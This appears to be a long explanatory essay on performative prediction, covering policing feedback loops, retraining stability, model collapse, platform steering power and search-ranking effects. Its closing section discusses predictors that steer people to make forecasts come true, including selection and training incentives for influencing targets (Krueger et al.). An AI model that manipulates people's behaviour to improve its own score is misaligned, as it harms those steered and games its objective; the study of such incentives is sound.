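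Suppose both areas have the same crime rate. An officer who chose between them by tossing a fair coin every morning would end up with about equal numbers of records from each. With the urn, A's share of the balls also settles, but at a random level that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and more data will not correct an uneven split.

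Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would give B 52.4% of them. They prove that B's share instead tends to 100%.

That result describes the limit, though, and the urn can take an extremely long time to get close to it. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and follows its average path, B's share reaches 90% after about 350 billion recorded crimes, which would take one officer several billion years. Until then, early luck matters far more than the one-point difference in crime. The urn is this slow because it keeps every old record. If a department with many officers used only the latest month's records, each retraining would multiply the odds in favour of B by 1.1, and B's share would go from 50% to 90% in about 23 months.

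Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, and gave each record a 1% chance of being deleted every day. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the first area. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn was sending all of them there.

These examples leave out crimes that residents report, which reach the police wherever the patrols go. Ensign and colleagues show that such reports reduce the error but don't remove it. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the officers' own discoveries, their formula gives the first Oakland area 59.9% of patrols, an error of three percentage points, instead of 100%. But reports may not match the true rates, and they cite evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime.

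They also propose a correction for the crimes that officers discover. If police spend 90% of their days in A, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those in B. In year-long simulations of PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, the forecasts varied wildly from run to run without the correction, but stayed around the correct share with it, though still noisy. The correction assumes that a patrol is as likely to discover a given crime in one area as in the other.

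### Why a stable model can be hard to find

A stable model can exist when ρ is above 1, even if retraining moves away from it, as it did when the outcome was 1 + 2θ. With one parameter and a continuous response, a deployer can find a stable model by bisection. They deploy the model at the midpoint of a range, check whether retraining would raise or lower the parameter, and keep the half of the range whose two ends retraining would move in opposite directions.

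With many parameters, there is no such shortcut. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. One example is finding a dead end in an enormous network of one-way streets, where each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. You start at a junction with a street out and none in. Your route can't loop, because the junction you returned to would need an extra street leading in, so you must eventually reach a dead end. But the route may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a fast method that works on every network. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, and a fast method for it would give fast methods for all the others. Finding a Nash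 equilibrium is another PPAD-complete problem.

The proof disguises a hard problem as one with only moderate influence. Take a function T whose fixed point is hard to find, and suppose that deploying θ produces data at

(1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

where λ is small. Under squared loss, retraining returns exactly this value, so the stable models are the fixed points of T. But the data now follow the model almost one for one, and ρ is at most 1 + λK, where K is the fastest rate at which T can change. The disguise has a price. A model's distance from its retrained version is only λ times its distance from T(θ), so the deployer has to find the stable model to a higher accuracy. For an accuracy of 0.001, the proof produces hard cases with ρ at about 1.07.

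The problem stays hard even with squared loss and a linear response, because each parameter must stay between 0 and 1 and the deployer doesn't know which of them will end up at a limit. Without those limits, the deployer would only have to solve a set of linear equations.

The paper proves that if a deployer can learn about the response only by deploying models and refitting them, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, even with unlimited computing power. These are worst cases, and a real bank's applicants may respond much more simply. But no general method is guaranteed to find a stable model quickly once ρ is clearly above 1.

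### Mixing models instead of choosing one

Choosing at random among several models avoids both this difficulty and the cases where no stable model exists. The proof by Farina and Perdomo uses an idea from online learning called regret:

Regret = total loss of the deployed models − total loss of the best single model on the same data

An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round tends to zero whatever data arrive. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps is no-regret for convex losses. Refitting to all past data is also no-regret if the loss is strongly convex.

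Suppose a no-regret algorithm deploys T models in turn, and one case arrives from each model's distribution. Choosing one of these T models at random gives a mixture. The mixture is δ-stable if, on the data it produces, no single model has an average loss more than δ below the mixture's.

By the definition of regret, no single model beats the sequence by more than Regret/T per case on the cases that arrived. Those cases may not match the full distributions they were drawn from, but the sampling error averages out to zero because the algorithm picks each model before the case arrives. So on average over the samples, the mixture is (Regret/T)-stable. As in online calibration, the guarantee holds against every opponent, including a population that reacts to the model in any way.

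In the example with no stable model, the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A deployer who alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 is always wrong by 0.51, for a squared loss of 0.2601. Half of the pooled outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the best single model for them is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. Alternating between the two models is therefore about 0.01-stable, since its loss is about 0.01 higher than the best single model's. Ordinary retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and has a loss of 1, which is 0.75 higher than the best single model's.

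The deployer can find a good mixture without knowing about the jump. Refitting to all past outcomes, starting from θ = 0, gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching 0.5. Farina and Perdomo's bound implies that the mixture of the first 1,000 models is 0.008-stable.

Stability of the mixture is a weaker property than stability of a single model, because it holds only if the deployer pools the data from all its models. In the data from the model that predicts 0.49, every outcome is 1, so a model that predicts 1 would be perfect on that data alone.

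The policing urn shows a more serious limitation. Suppose we treat B's share of the balls as a forecast that the next recorded crime will be in B. That share is the average of the past records, so it is the forecast with the lowest squared loss on them. Drawing from the urn therefore amounts to refitting to all past data, which is a no-regret algorithm, so the theorem applies. Once nearly all patrols go to B, nearly all records come from B, and no other forecast does noticeably better on those records. Farina and Perdomo write that their result helps to explain why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. This is true of the loops they mean, in which the deployer keeps having to replace the model, but people living in B might also call the concentration of patrols there a runaway feedback loop.

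The theorem also covers several deployers who share a population. If each runs a no-regret algorithm, the mixture of their joint choices is stable for all of them, however many there are. Earlier convergence results required a combined measure of their influence ratios to be below 1, which becomes harder to satisfy as more deployers join.

Convexity of the loss still matters. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo use the loss 1 − (y − θ)², which falls as the prediction θ moves away from the outcome y. Suppose θ is between 0 and 1 and the outcome always equals the prediction. For any mixture, either 0 or 1 then has a loss at least 1/4 lower on the same data, so no mixture is close to stable. Neural networks don't have convex losses either, so the guarantee doesn't automatically cover them.

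### Recovering a signal

A model can be stable without reflecting anything except its own influence. Hardt asks when retraining will pick up something that the model did not cause, and assumes that

average outcome = a × signal + b × prediction

The outcome might be how long people watch a video. The signal is the video's quality, which doesn't depend on the model, and a is the signal's strength. The feedback b is positive because the service shows videos more prominently when their predicted watch time is high.

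Hardt adds a penalty, d × prediction², to the squared loss. Such penalties, called regularization, usually serve to stop a model from fitting noise. In this case the penalty shrinks each new prediction:

next prediction = (a × signal + b × current prediction) / (1 + d)

If b is smaller in size than 1 + d, retraining converges to the signal multiplied by a/(1 + d − b). Take a = 1 and b = 2, and a video whose quality is worth 10 minutes:

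| Retrainings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 150 | None |
| Penalty d = 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.38 | 4.69 | 5 |

Without the penalty the predictions diverge. With it they converge to half the signal, although the feedback is twice as strong as the signal.

But the final prediction is much too low. The service predicts 5 minutes, and people watch for 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 minutes, four times as long. The penalty always produces this kind of error, because it sets each prediction to the average outcome divided by 1 + d. The service can't fix the error by raising its prediction to 20, since people would then watch for 50 minutes. The only accurate prediction is the stable one without the penalty, a/(1 − b) times the signal, which here is −10 minutes, an impossible watch time.

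Retraining recovers the relative quality of the videos. A video worth 20 minutes would get a prediction of 10, so the predictions rank the videos correctly. Their absolute level depends on the penalty, which the deployer chooses. With d = 1.5, the first video's prediction would be 20 minutes instead of 5. Hardt accepts this and concludes that the ranking is right but the absolute numbers aren't. A correct ranking may be enough for a service that only has to put videos in order, but a bank that sets interest rates from predicted losses needs the right numbers, and predictions of a quarter of its real losses could ruin it.

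Even the ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose a second video is worth only 8 minutes but gains more from a prominent place, so its b is 3. With d = 3, its prediction settles at 8/(4 − 3) = 8 minutes, above the better video's 5. Hardt derives the formula for unequal feedback, but the conclusion about rankings doesn't hold in that case.

When only the order matters, the service can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of the signal whenever b is positive and the same for every video, unless the starting predictions are exactly opposite to the signal. The service then doesn't need to know how strong the feedback is, as it would to choose a penalty.

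Hardt's method calculates the stable model from the first two changes. It also recovers the signal, even when retraining diverges. In the row without a penalty, those changes are 10 and 20 minutes, so b is 2 and the signal contributes 10 minutes. The method fails if the signal or the feedback changes between rounds.

In Hardt's closing illustration, clicks depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on an item's quality, and repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. This is less surprising than it looks, because b is 0.9 and retraining therefore converges without any penalty. It takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of the initial error.

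For the department that uses only the latest month's records, each retraining adds log 1.1 to the log odds in favour of B. This is Hardt's equation with a signal of log 1.1 and a feedback of 1, so retraining without a penalty never settles. If the department halved the log odds after each retraining (d = 1), the odds would converge to 1.1 and B would get the correct 52.4% of patrols. A heavier penalty, d = 3, would give B 50.8%. The department can choose the right penalty in this case because it knows that discoveries are proportional to patrols.

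### Language models that learn from model output

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, largely from text on the web. As language models write more of that text, the training data increasingly depend on earlier deployments. Researchers call the damage this can do "model collapse".

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested it on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained the model further on a set of Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a reader as uncertain as the model. When later generations got none of the original articles, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. When each generation also got a random 10%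 of the originals, there was only minor degradation. (The second group also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original articles may not explain the whole difference.)

Rare text disappears first. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 of the items a model generates, a sample of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that learns only from that sample may never produce the phrase again, just as the police never record crime in an area they have stopped visiting. In the simplest mathematical version, where each model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, items keep disappearing until the model generates only one, over and over.

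In that experiment, each generation's output replaced the previous one's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares this with adding each generation's output to a growing pool that keeps the original data. The researchers trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Test loss rose from one generation to the next when the data was replaced, while accumulating the data kept the loss level or lowered it.

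The accumulated pool was also larger, which could have explained the result. So they tried replacing the data with an equally large set consisting only of model output, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. They also proved a version of the result for linear regression. When new data replace old, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. When data accumulate, the nth generation adds error proportional to 1/n², so the total stays below a fixed limit.

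Accumulation worked less well for images. In a test on photographs of faces, the loss still rose slowly and the models stopped producing details such as glasses. In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the result shows that keeping the first dataset preserves what was in it, whether or not people wrote it.

Hardt's analysis adds fresh human text and assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so nothing is lost through sampling. Under these assumptions, a model trained only on its own output would stay the same. If a fixed share of each round's data is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's error shrinks by that share every round. With 10% fresh text, 22 rounds remove 90% of the initial error. The error still approaches zero if the share falls over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so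 on meet this condition, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do not.

Keeping old output protects a model from forgetting, but it also preserves early mistakes and makes this correction much slower. If each round adds data that is 10% human text and 90% model output, and no data is discarded, the error falls with the tenth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

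Hardt's equation can be extended to include sampling error when the model estimates a simple quantity, such as average sentence length. The variance of the estimate grows every round without limit if none of the data is fresh, but levels off at about 5.3 times the variance from a single round's sample if 10% is fresh. Even with that 10%, the model is less accurate than one trained on the same total amount of text, all written by humans.

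Researchers disagree about how dangerous model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's improvement. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who define collapse as error that keeps growing over generations, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

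The kind of synthetic data matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied large-scale training with a single round of synthetic data and found that the right kind, mixed with natural text, helped substantially, though textbook-style synthetic text showed patterns like those of model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, provided that the other model learns only from stable sources. A builder therefore mainly needs to know whether something outside the loop keeps correcting the data, as residents' reports did for the police. How much correction is enough remains unsettled, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

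### When human text changes too

Hardt's result assumes that human text stays fixed. If people pick up words and phrases from chatbots, new human text also carries the models' influence, and a builder can't remove that influence by filtering out all machine-written text.

Suppose we change the equation so that people's writing moves a fifth of the way from how they would write without chatbots towards the latest model's style. If fresh text makes up 10% of the training data, it then corrects the model only as much as 8% would have without this shift, so removing 90% of the initial error takes 28 rounds instead of 22. The model still converges to the language people would have used without chatbots.

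That changes if the new habits last. Children and students would learn from people who have already changed how they write, so the human text that anchors retraining would drift, and retraining could no longer return the model to a fixed language. This isn't necessarily bad, since languages have always changed through contact, but a builder could no longer treat human text as independent of the model.

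The size of this influence is hard to measure. If words that chatbots overuse become more common in published articles, people may have adopted them, or chatbots may have written more of the articles. Unscripted speech is better evidence, because the speaker produces the words unaided. Even then, a researcher has to estimate how the words' frequency would have changed without chatbots.

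## Finding the best model, and the power to steer people

Retraining is a way to find a stable model. A deployer who wants the lowest loss after people have responded to the model needs the optimal model instead, which is usually harder to find.

### Two obstacles

Performative risk can have several low points even when the loss has only one. In the fundraising campaign whose backers follow a published forecast closely, the squared loss for any fixed chance of success is a bowl-shaped curve, lowest where the forecast equals that chance. But the chance changes with the forecast p, and for forecasts up to 80% the loss after publication is 0.024 + 0.922p − 0.94p².

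| Published forecast | 0% | 25% | 49% | 65% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.024 | 0.196 | 0.250 | 0.226 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

A forecaster who starts at 60% and keeps every small change that lowers the loss will end up at 80%, with a loss of 0.16. The best forecast is 0%, but the loss rises before it falls on the way there, and the forecaster can't tell from the losses near 80% that a better forecast exists.

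The second obstacle is that data from the current model give only part of the slope of the performative risk. The missing part comes from the change in the data. For the biased coin, with μ and ε both 0.2, it is −0.4θ, and the bank can't calculate it without knowing ε.

### When small steps are enough

If the performative risk is convex, a deployer can reach the optimum by moving downhill, without getting stuck at a lesser low point. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk curves upwards at a rate of at least γ − 2εβ under a condition they call mixture dominance. The condition concerns any two models and a third partway between them. The third model's data must never give a higher average loss than the corresponding mixture of the first two models' data, whichever model is tested on them. The coin meets this condition because its chance of heads changes in a straight line with θ. Its γ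 and β are both 2, so the guaranteed curvature is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which is also the exact figure. The fundraising forecast has an influence ratio of 0.97, far above the limit of 1/2 for this guarantee.

In some problems, the performative risk is convex however strongly the model influences the data, so the optimum can be easy to reach even when retraining fails completely. In the earlier example where the outcome was 1 + 2θ, retraining gave 1, 3, 7, 15 and never settled. The performative risk there is (1 + 2θ − θ)² = (1 + θ)², which is convex and has its minimum at θ = −1. Miller and colleagues show that the risk is often convex when deployment shifts or stretches the data in proportion to the model's parameters.

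Even on a convex problem, the deployer still has to find out which changes to the model lower the risk. A derivative-free method deploys slightly altered versions of the current model and compares their losses. It requires almost no assumptions about how people respond, but it needs a lot of data. For the coin, the loss is 0.184 at θ = 0.3 and 0.186 at θ = 0.4, and it would take about 175,000 tosses under each model for that difference to reach two standard errors. In general, getting within Δ of the lowest risk takes a number of cases proportional to d²/Δ², where d is the number of parameters, and the method keeps deploying new variants throughout.

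Miller and colleagues propose a more efficient two-stage method for data that shift in proportion to the parameters. First the deployer releases randomly chosen models and fits a straight line to how the data shift. It also collects data under a model with all parameters at zero. It can then simulate the data for any other model and find the best one without further deployments. For the coin, the bank could collect 10,000 tosses at θ = 0 and another 10,000 at θ = 0.4. It would see about 70% and 78%, and would estimate ε as 0.08/0.4 = 0.2 and the optimum as 0.333, with a standard error of about 0.013 for the optimum.

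The number of cases this two-stage method needs grows only with d/Δ. In the credit-scoring simulator that Perdomo and colleagues built, a few thousand were enough, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. However, the simulator was an easy test because its applicants shift their features linearly, exactly as the two-stage method assumes. The deployments may also be unacceptable in practice, because the method as published releases a new random model for every case in its first stage, and a lender can't hand out random credit scores.

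Izzo, Ying and Zou's "performative gradient descent" (2021) estimates the missing part of the slope while it runs, so it needs no separate round of experiments. If the bank moves from θ = 0 to 0.1 and defaults among applicants with poor records rise from 70% to 72%, it can infer that ε is about 0.2 and include the extra −0.4θ in its next step. With a step size of 0.25, its next models are 0.17, 0.219 and 0.253, on the way to 0.333. The method assumes a known general form for the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a version in which the data are a mixture of bell curves whose centres depend on the model. The method reuses deployments that gradient descent would make anyway, but small steps produce small changes that are hard to measure. With 400 tosses per model, the two-point rise would have a standard error of about three points. The method also only goes downhill, so on the fundraising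 problem it could still end at 80%.

Retraining can reach the optimum if the deployer adds the right penalty to the loss. Kabra and Patel derive a formula for this penalty when deployment changes both the average and the spread of an outcome. For the coin, the right penalty is negative, a bonus of 0.2θ² for exaggerated scores. But the 0.2 is ε, so the deployer needs to know ε to calculate the bonus, and Kabra and Patel acknowledge that their formula also needs quantities a deployer wouldn't normally know.

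### Searching the whole range

When the performative risk has several local minima, the deployer has to explore more widely. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, by Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, adapts methods for the "bandit" problem, in which a gambler must divide their plays between familiar and untried slot machines. The goal is to minimize the sum of PR(θ) − PR(θ_PO) over all deployments, so trying a model with high performative risk counts against the method.

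An ordinary gambler learns only what the chosen machine paid, but a deployer sees a whole dataset and can calculate how every other model would have done on it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, the method combines these calculations with the earlier bound on how much a model's loss can change on deployment. That bound is Lε times the model's distance from the one that produced the data.

Suppose the bank knows that ε is at most 0.2 and considers values of θ from 0 to 0.5, for which L is 1. It deploys the ordinary model, θ = 0.2, and gets a loss of 0.194. On the same data, θ = 0.5 has a loss of 0.26. Deploying θ = 0.5 could lower its loss by at most 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, to 0.20, which is still above 0.194, so the bank can rule it out without trying it. The same calculation rules out every θ below 0.08 or above 0.48. If the bank then deploys θ = 0.4, only models between about 0.23 and 0.40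 remain.

This method works without convexity, but the deployer must know an upper limit on ε before starting. The search also gets much harder with more parameters. According to *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023), the bandit method's risk after n cases exceeds the lowest possible risk by roughly n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters, halving that excess would take about 2,000 times as many cases.

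Lin and Zrnic ask whether a deployer would do better with a simple model of people's responses, even a wrong one. Their method generalizes the two-stage approach. The deployer releases a varied set of models, fits a chosen formula for D(θ) to the results, and finds the model that would be best if the formula were true. They prove that

excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

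The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk under the best-fitting version of the formula. More data can't reduce it. The statistical error comes from having a limited sample of n cases and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the sample halves it.

One of their examples is a coin whose chance of heads is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ² when the model predicts θ. If μ is 0.2 and η is 0.1, a deployer who wrongly assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ, will settle on β = 0.275 after trying many values of θ.

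| Method | Prediction θ | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining to the stable model | 0.68 | 0.216 |
| Best model under the wrong formula | 0.81 | 0.205 |
| True optimum | 1.00 | 0.200 |

The wrong formula still achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement over retraining. In Lin and Zrnic's simulations, their method also levelled off quickly, at a loss that depended on how wrong the formula was, while the derivative-free method improved slowly. In one test, they assumed that an applicant's cost grows with the square of the size of a change, when the true power was 2.5 or 3. They couldn't run Izzo, Ying and Zou's method in that test because the simulated data had no smooth density.

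For an organisation with a few thousand cases and some idea of how people respond, fitting a formula is the most practical of these methods. But a formula that fits most people can be badly wrong for a small group, and Lin and Zrnic warn that this could lead to unfair decisions. They also concede that their method may be of little use to someone who knows almost nothing about how people respond.

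### Learning and steering

A method that finds the optimal model doesn't distinguish between learning, which fits the model to people as they are, and steering, which changes people so that they are easier to predict.

Miller and colleagues give an extreme example of the difference, in which outcomes average exactly what the model predicts and have a standard deviation equal to that average. For example, a study app might tell a pupil how many hours they will work next week, and the pupil's actual hours would then follow this pattern.

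| Forecast | Average hours worked | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 | 100 |
| 5 hours | 5 | 25 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
| 0 hours | 0 | 0 |

Every one of these forecasts is right on average and performatively stable. The optimal forecast is zero, which makes the pupil stop working. If the app has been forecasting ten hours, a forecast of zero would describe the pupil's past behavior worse, with a loss of 200 on the old data, twice that of the current forecast. But the new forecast then changes the pupil's behavior, which lowers the loss by 200 and makes the app perfectly accurate.

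Steering can also help people, for instance if a warning system gets nearly every struggling student to graduate. The loss alone doesn't show whether people are better or worse off.

A commercial platform has more options than the study app. In *Performative Power*, Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video service could reward creators for making consistent videos, to make their audiences more predictable. It could also recommend addictive videos to get people to watch more. Whether such strategies are worth trying depends on how much the firm can change what people do.

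### Measuring the power to steer

Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where the sum runs over the people u in a population U. F is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm. z(u) is a person's data under the current algorithm, z_f(u) is what their data would be after change f, and "dist" measures the difference. "Sup" picks out the largest average change, or the limit if there is no largest. Because the definition averages distances, increases for some people don't cancel decreases for others.

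For the navigation service with 1,000 drivers and an empty side road, dist could be the change in a driver's travel time. Sending 375 drivers down the side road then changes the average trip by 2.8 minutes, and sending all of them changes it by 5. The service's power is therefore 5 minutes, but it would use all of that power only by slowing everyone down. If dist instead records whether a driver changes roads, the service's power is 1, the maximum. Power depends on the population, the possible changes and the distance, so an investigator has to choose these before interpreting the number.

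Power limits what a firm can gain by steering. Let θ_SL be the model that ordinary supervised learning picks from data collected under an earlier model. Hardt and colleagues prove that

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP

The reason is that any possible model's data are within P of the current data, so two models' data are at most 2P apart. The loss of θ_SL can then rise by at most 2LP when the firm deploys it, and the optimal model can gain at most 2LP by moving the data in its favour. A firm with no power might as well use ordinary learning, but the bound can be loose for a firm with some power. The bank in the coin example can change at most a tenth of its borrowers' outcomes, so with L at 1 the bound is 0.4, while the optimal model's advantage over the ordinary one is 0.011.

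Competition can reduce this power. In the earlier lending example, a loan was worth 100 and raising a credit score took effort equivalent to 2 per point, so applicants would raise their scores by up to 50 points. If they could get something worth 60 elsewhere without effort, the loan would be worth only 40 more to them, and they would raise their scores by at most 20 points. Hardt and colleagues also study two firms that offer identical services to people who always choose the better deal. Each firm lowers its cut-off until going lower would lose money. Neither can then make applicants raise their scores further, because they would go to its rival, so both firms have zero power. This is an extreme case, because real borrowers don't compare every lender or switch freely.

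With many firms sharing one population, the result of everyone optimizing approaches the stable model. Suppose the coin's borrowers are divided equally among lenders that all predict the same pool of outcomes. A single lender chooses θ = 0.333. Two lenders choose 0.286, ten choose 0.256, and a very large number choose 0.25, because each has almost no influence of its own. If the lenders colluded, they would go back to 0.333. (The two banks that reached 0.5 in an earlier example each had the full influence of a single bank, so adding the second doubled the total.)

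### What a place in the ranking is worth

Measuring power exactly would require testing every change a firm could make. A lower limit is much easier to get, because P is at least as large as the effect of any one possible change. For a search engine, an obvious change to test is swapping the first two results.

Let Y₀ be 1 if a person clicks the top result in its usual place and 0 if not, and let Y₁ be the same for that result after the swap. The causal effect of position is the absolute value of the average of Y₁ − Y₀. Hardt and colleagues prove that P is at least this large, because the firm could make the swap for everyone at once, and the total change in a person's clicks can't be smaller than the change for one result. The proof assumes that one person's clicks don't depend on what other people see.

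Hardt and colleagues apply this to a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who compared adverts that narrowly won or narrowly missed the first slot. The first slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per impression than the second, where the average was 0.0233. Hardt and colleagues call this 21% increase a substantial ability to shape which adverts people click. It matters a great deal to an advertiser, but it is small as a measure of power over users, at about one extra click for every 208 times an advert appears. The figure is only a lower limit on that power.

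Clicks on ordinary search results respond more strongly. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this from outside the search companies. They built a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing results before users saw them, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Over five months they collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 people, who used the internet as usual.

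| Change on Google | Fall in clicks on the first result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 42% |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Moved down, with adverts or shopping boxes added | 66% |

The last figure is an average over searches where Google would normally show such adverts or boxes. The effect was larger on Bing, but that estimate is less certain because participants made few searches there. The effect was also larger for searches with many candidate results.

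Because the extension randomized each search, the results are good evidence that position itself changes what people click. It is less clear how far they apply to other people, since 57,000 searches by about 80 people contain much less information than one search each by 57,000 people. The effect of position might also shrink if Google permanently put worse results first. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) suggests that people who notice a poor ranking may stop trusting it and look further down the page. Its experiment at Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services, swapped only one adjacent pair of results in each test search.

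Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed their experiment around a competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its results, often by several places, and put its own in eye-catching boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

To estimate Google's power over a rival, an investigator also needs to know how much of the rival's traffic passes through Google. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example in which 80% of a site's visitors from search come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results. They take the average effect of demotion to be four-fifths of 66%, since the second result has fewer clicks to lose. Multiplying 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 gives about 30% of the site's traffic. They call this a conservative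 lower limit, which is too strong because the 70% is assumed, though the 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision. If the 70% were 40%, the result would be about 17%.

### Is the loss function to blame?

Steering may seem to be a problem only if the loss is badly chosen. The study app's owner asked for a low squared error and got one. On this view, someone who cares about the pupil's work should include it in the loss.

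Miller and colleagues discuss adding a term to the performative risk that depends on the outcomes. A lender, for example, could add a penalty for outcomes far from a desired default rate. If deployment shifts or stretches the data in proportion to the parameters, and their other conditions for convexity hold, the performative risk stays convex after adding any convex function of the outcomes. The deployer can therefore use the same methods as before.

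Suppose the app's owner subtracts v from the loss for every hour the pupil works. With a forecast of h hours, the average loss becomes h² − vh, which is lowest at h = v/2. If v is 2, the app will forecast one hour and the pupil will work one hour on average. If v is 20, both figures will be ten. If the owner instead penalizes the squared distance between the pupil's hours and a target of ten, the optimal forecast never goes above five, however heavy the penalty, because the penalty also grows with the variation in the pupil's hours.

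The objection is right that a different loss can make the optimal model much better for people, but it assumes that the owner is looking for that model. Retraining compares models on fixed data, where the pupil's hours are already settled, so the new term is the same for every model. Miller and colleagues point out that retraining therefore ignores it. An owner who added welfare to the loss and kept retraining would get the same forecasts as before. To take account of welfare, the owner has to know how forecasts change what pupils do, and someone who wanted to steer pupils for profit would need the same knowledge.

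Someone then has to choose v. Data on pupils' hours can't determine how much forecasting error an hour of work is worth, and the pupil, the school and the app's owner might all disagree. The owner would normally decide, and might value time spent in the app more than time spent working. A lender that cares only about accuracy has no reason to count what applicants spend on raising their scores.

A regulator could require firms to include such costs, but would then have to check what a firm's algorithm optimizes. But Hardt and colleagues note that an investigator can estimate performative power without knowing the firm's objective, and the browser extension study did so without Google's help. They also distinguish power from harm. A search engine that can move 42% of a result's clicks can demote a rival or a fraudulent site, and an investigator has to find out which it did.

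## Whether training rewards a predictor for influencing its target

A study app that picks the forecast with the lowest loss after the pupil sees it will forecast zero hours of work, because that forecast stops the pupil from working and so comes true. But most training never compares forecasts by their loss after publication, so this example doesn't show whether such training would also produce a predictor that steers people.

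Suppose investors read a published forecast of the chance that a start-up will survive. If the forecast is below 70%, they hold back, and the start-up has a 50% chance of surviving. If the forecast is 70% or more, they invest, and the chance is 95%. Forecasts of 50% and 95% are therefore both self-fulfilling. A model could come to publish 95% in three ways.

It could happen by accident. If a model starts by giving such start-ups a 75% chance of survival, 95% of them survive, and retraining moves its prediction to 95%. If it had started at 60%, retraining would have moved it to 50%.

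Selection could also favor a predictor that influences its target. A developer might run copies of the model in separate markets, from different starting points, and keep those with the lowest loss. The expected squared loss is 0.0475 for copies that publish 95% and 0.25 for copies that publish 50%, so the developer would keep only the copies that publish 95%.

Finally, the model could work out what each possible forecast would cause and publish 95% because its effects give it the best expected score.

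The forecast alone doesn't show which of these happened, but a change in the investors' behaviour might. Suppose they start to pull their money out whenever the forecast is below 20%, which leaves the start-up with a 1% chance. A model that chooses forecasts for their effects, and has information about the change, will switch to 1%, where its loss is 0.0099. A model that reached 95% by accident or selection will stay there, at least until the developer selects again, because that forecast is still accurate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a similar test for language models. The tester tells the model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, asks which experiment they will run next and how it will turn out, and checks whether the answers lean towards simple experiments.

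### An incentive that training can hide

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when selection rewards a learner for influencing its data. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change in the data that an algorithm itself causes. They call the incentive to cause such a change hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

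In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, in every round. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner's prediction for B is above 0.5, A will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero for both has an average squared loss of 2 per round. A learner that always predicts zero for A and just over 0.5 for B has an average loss of about 1.25, all of it from B.

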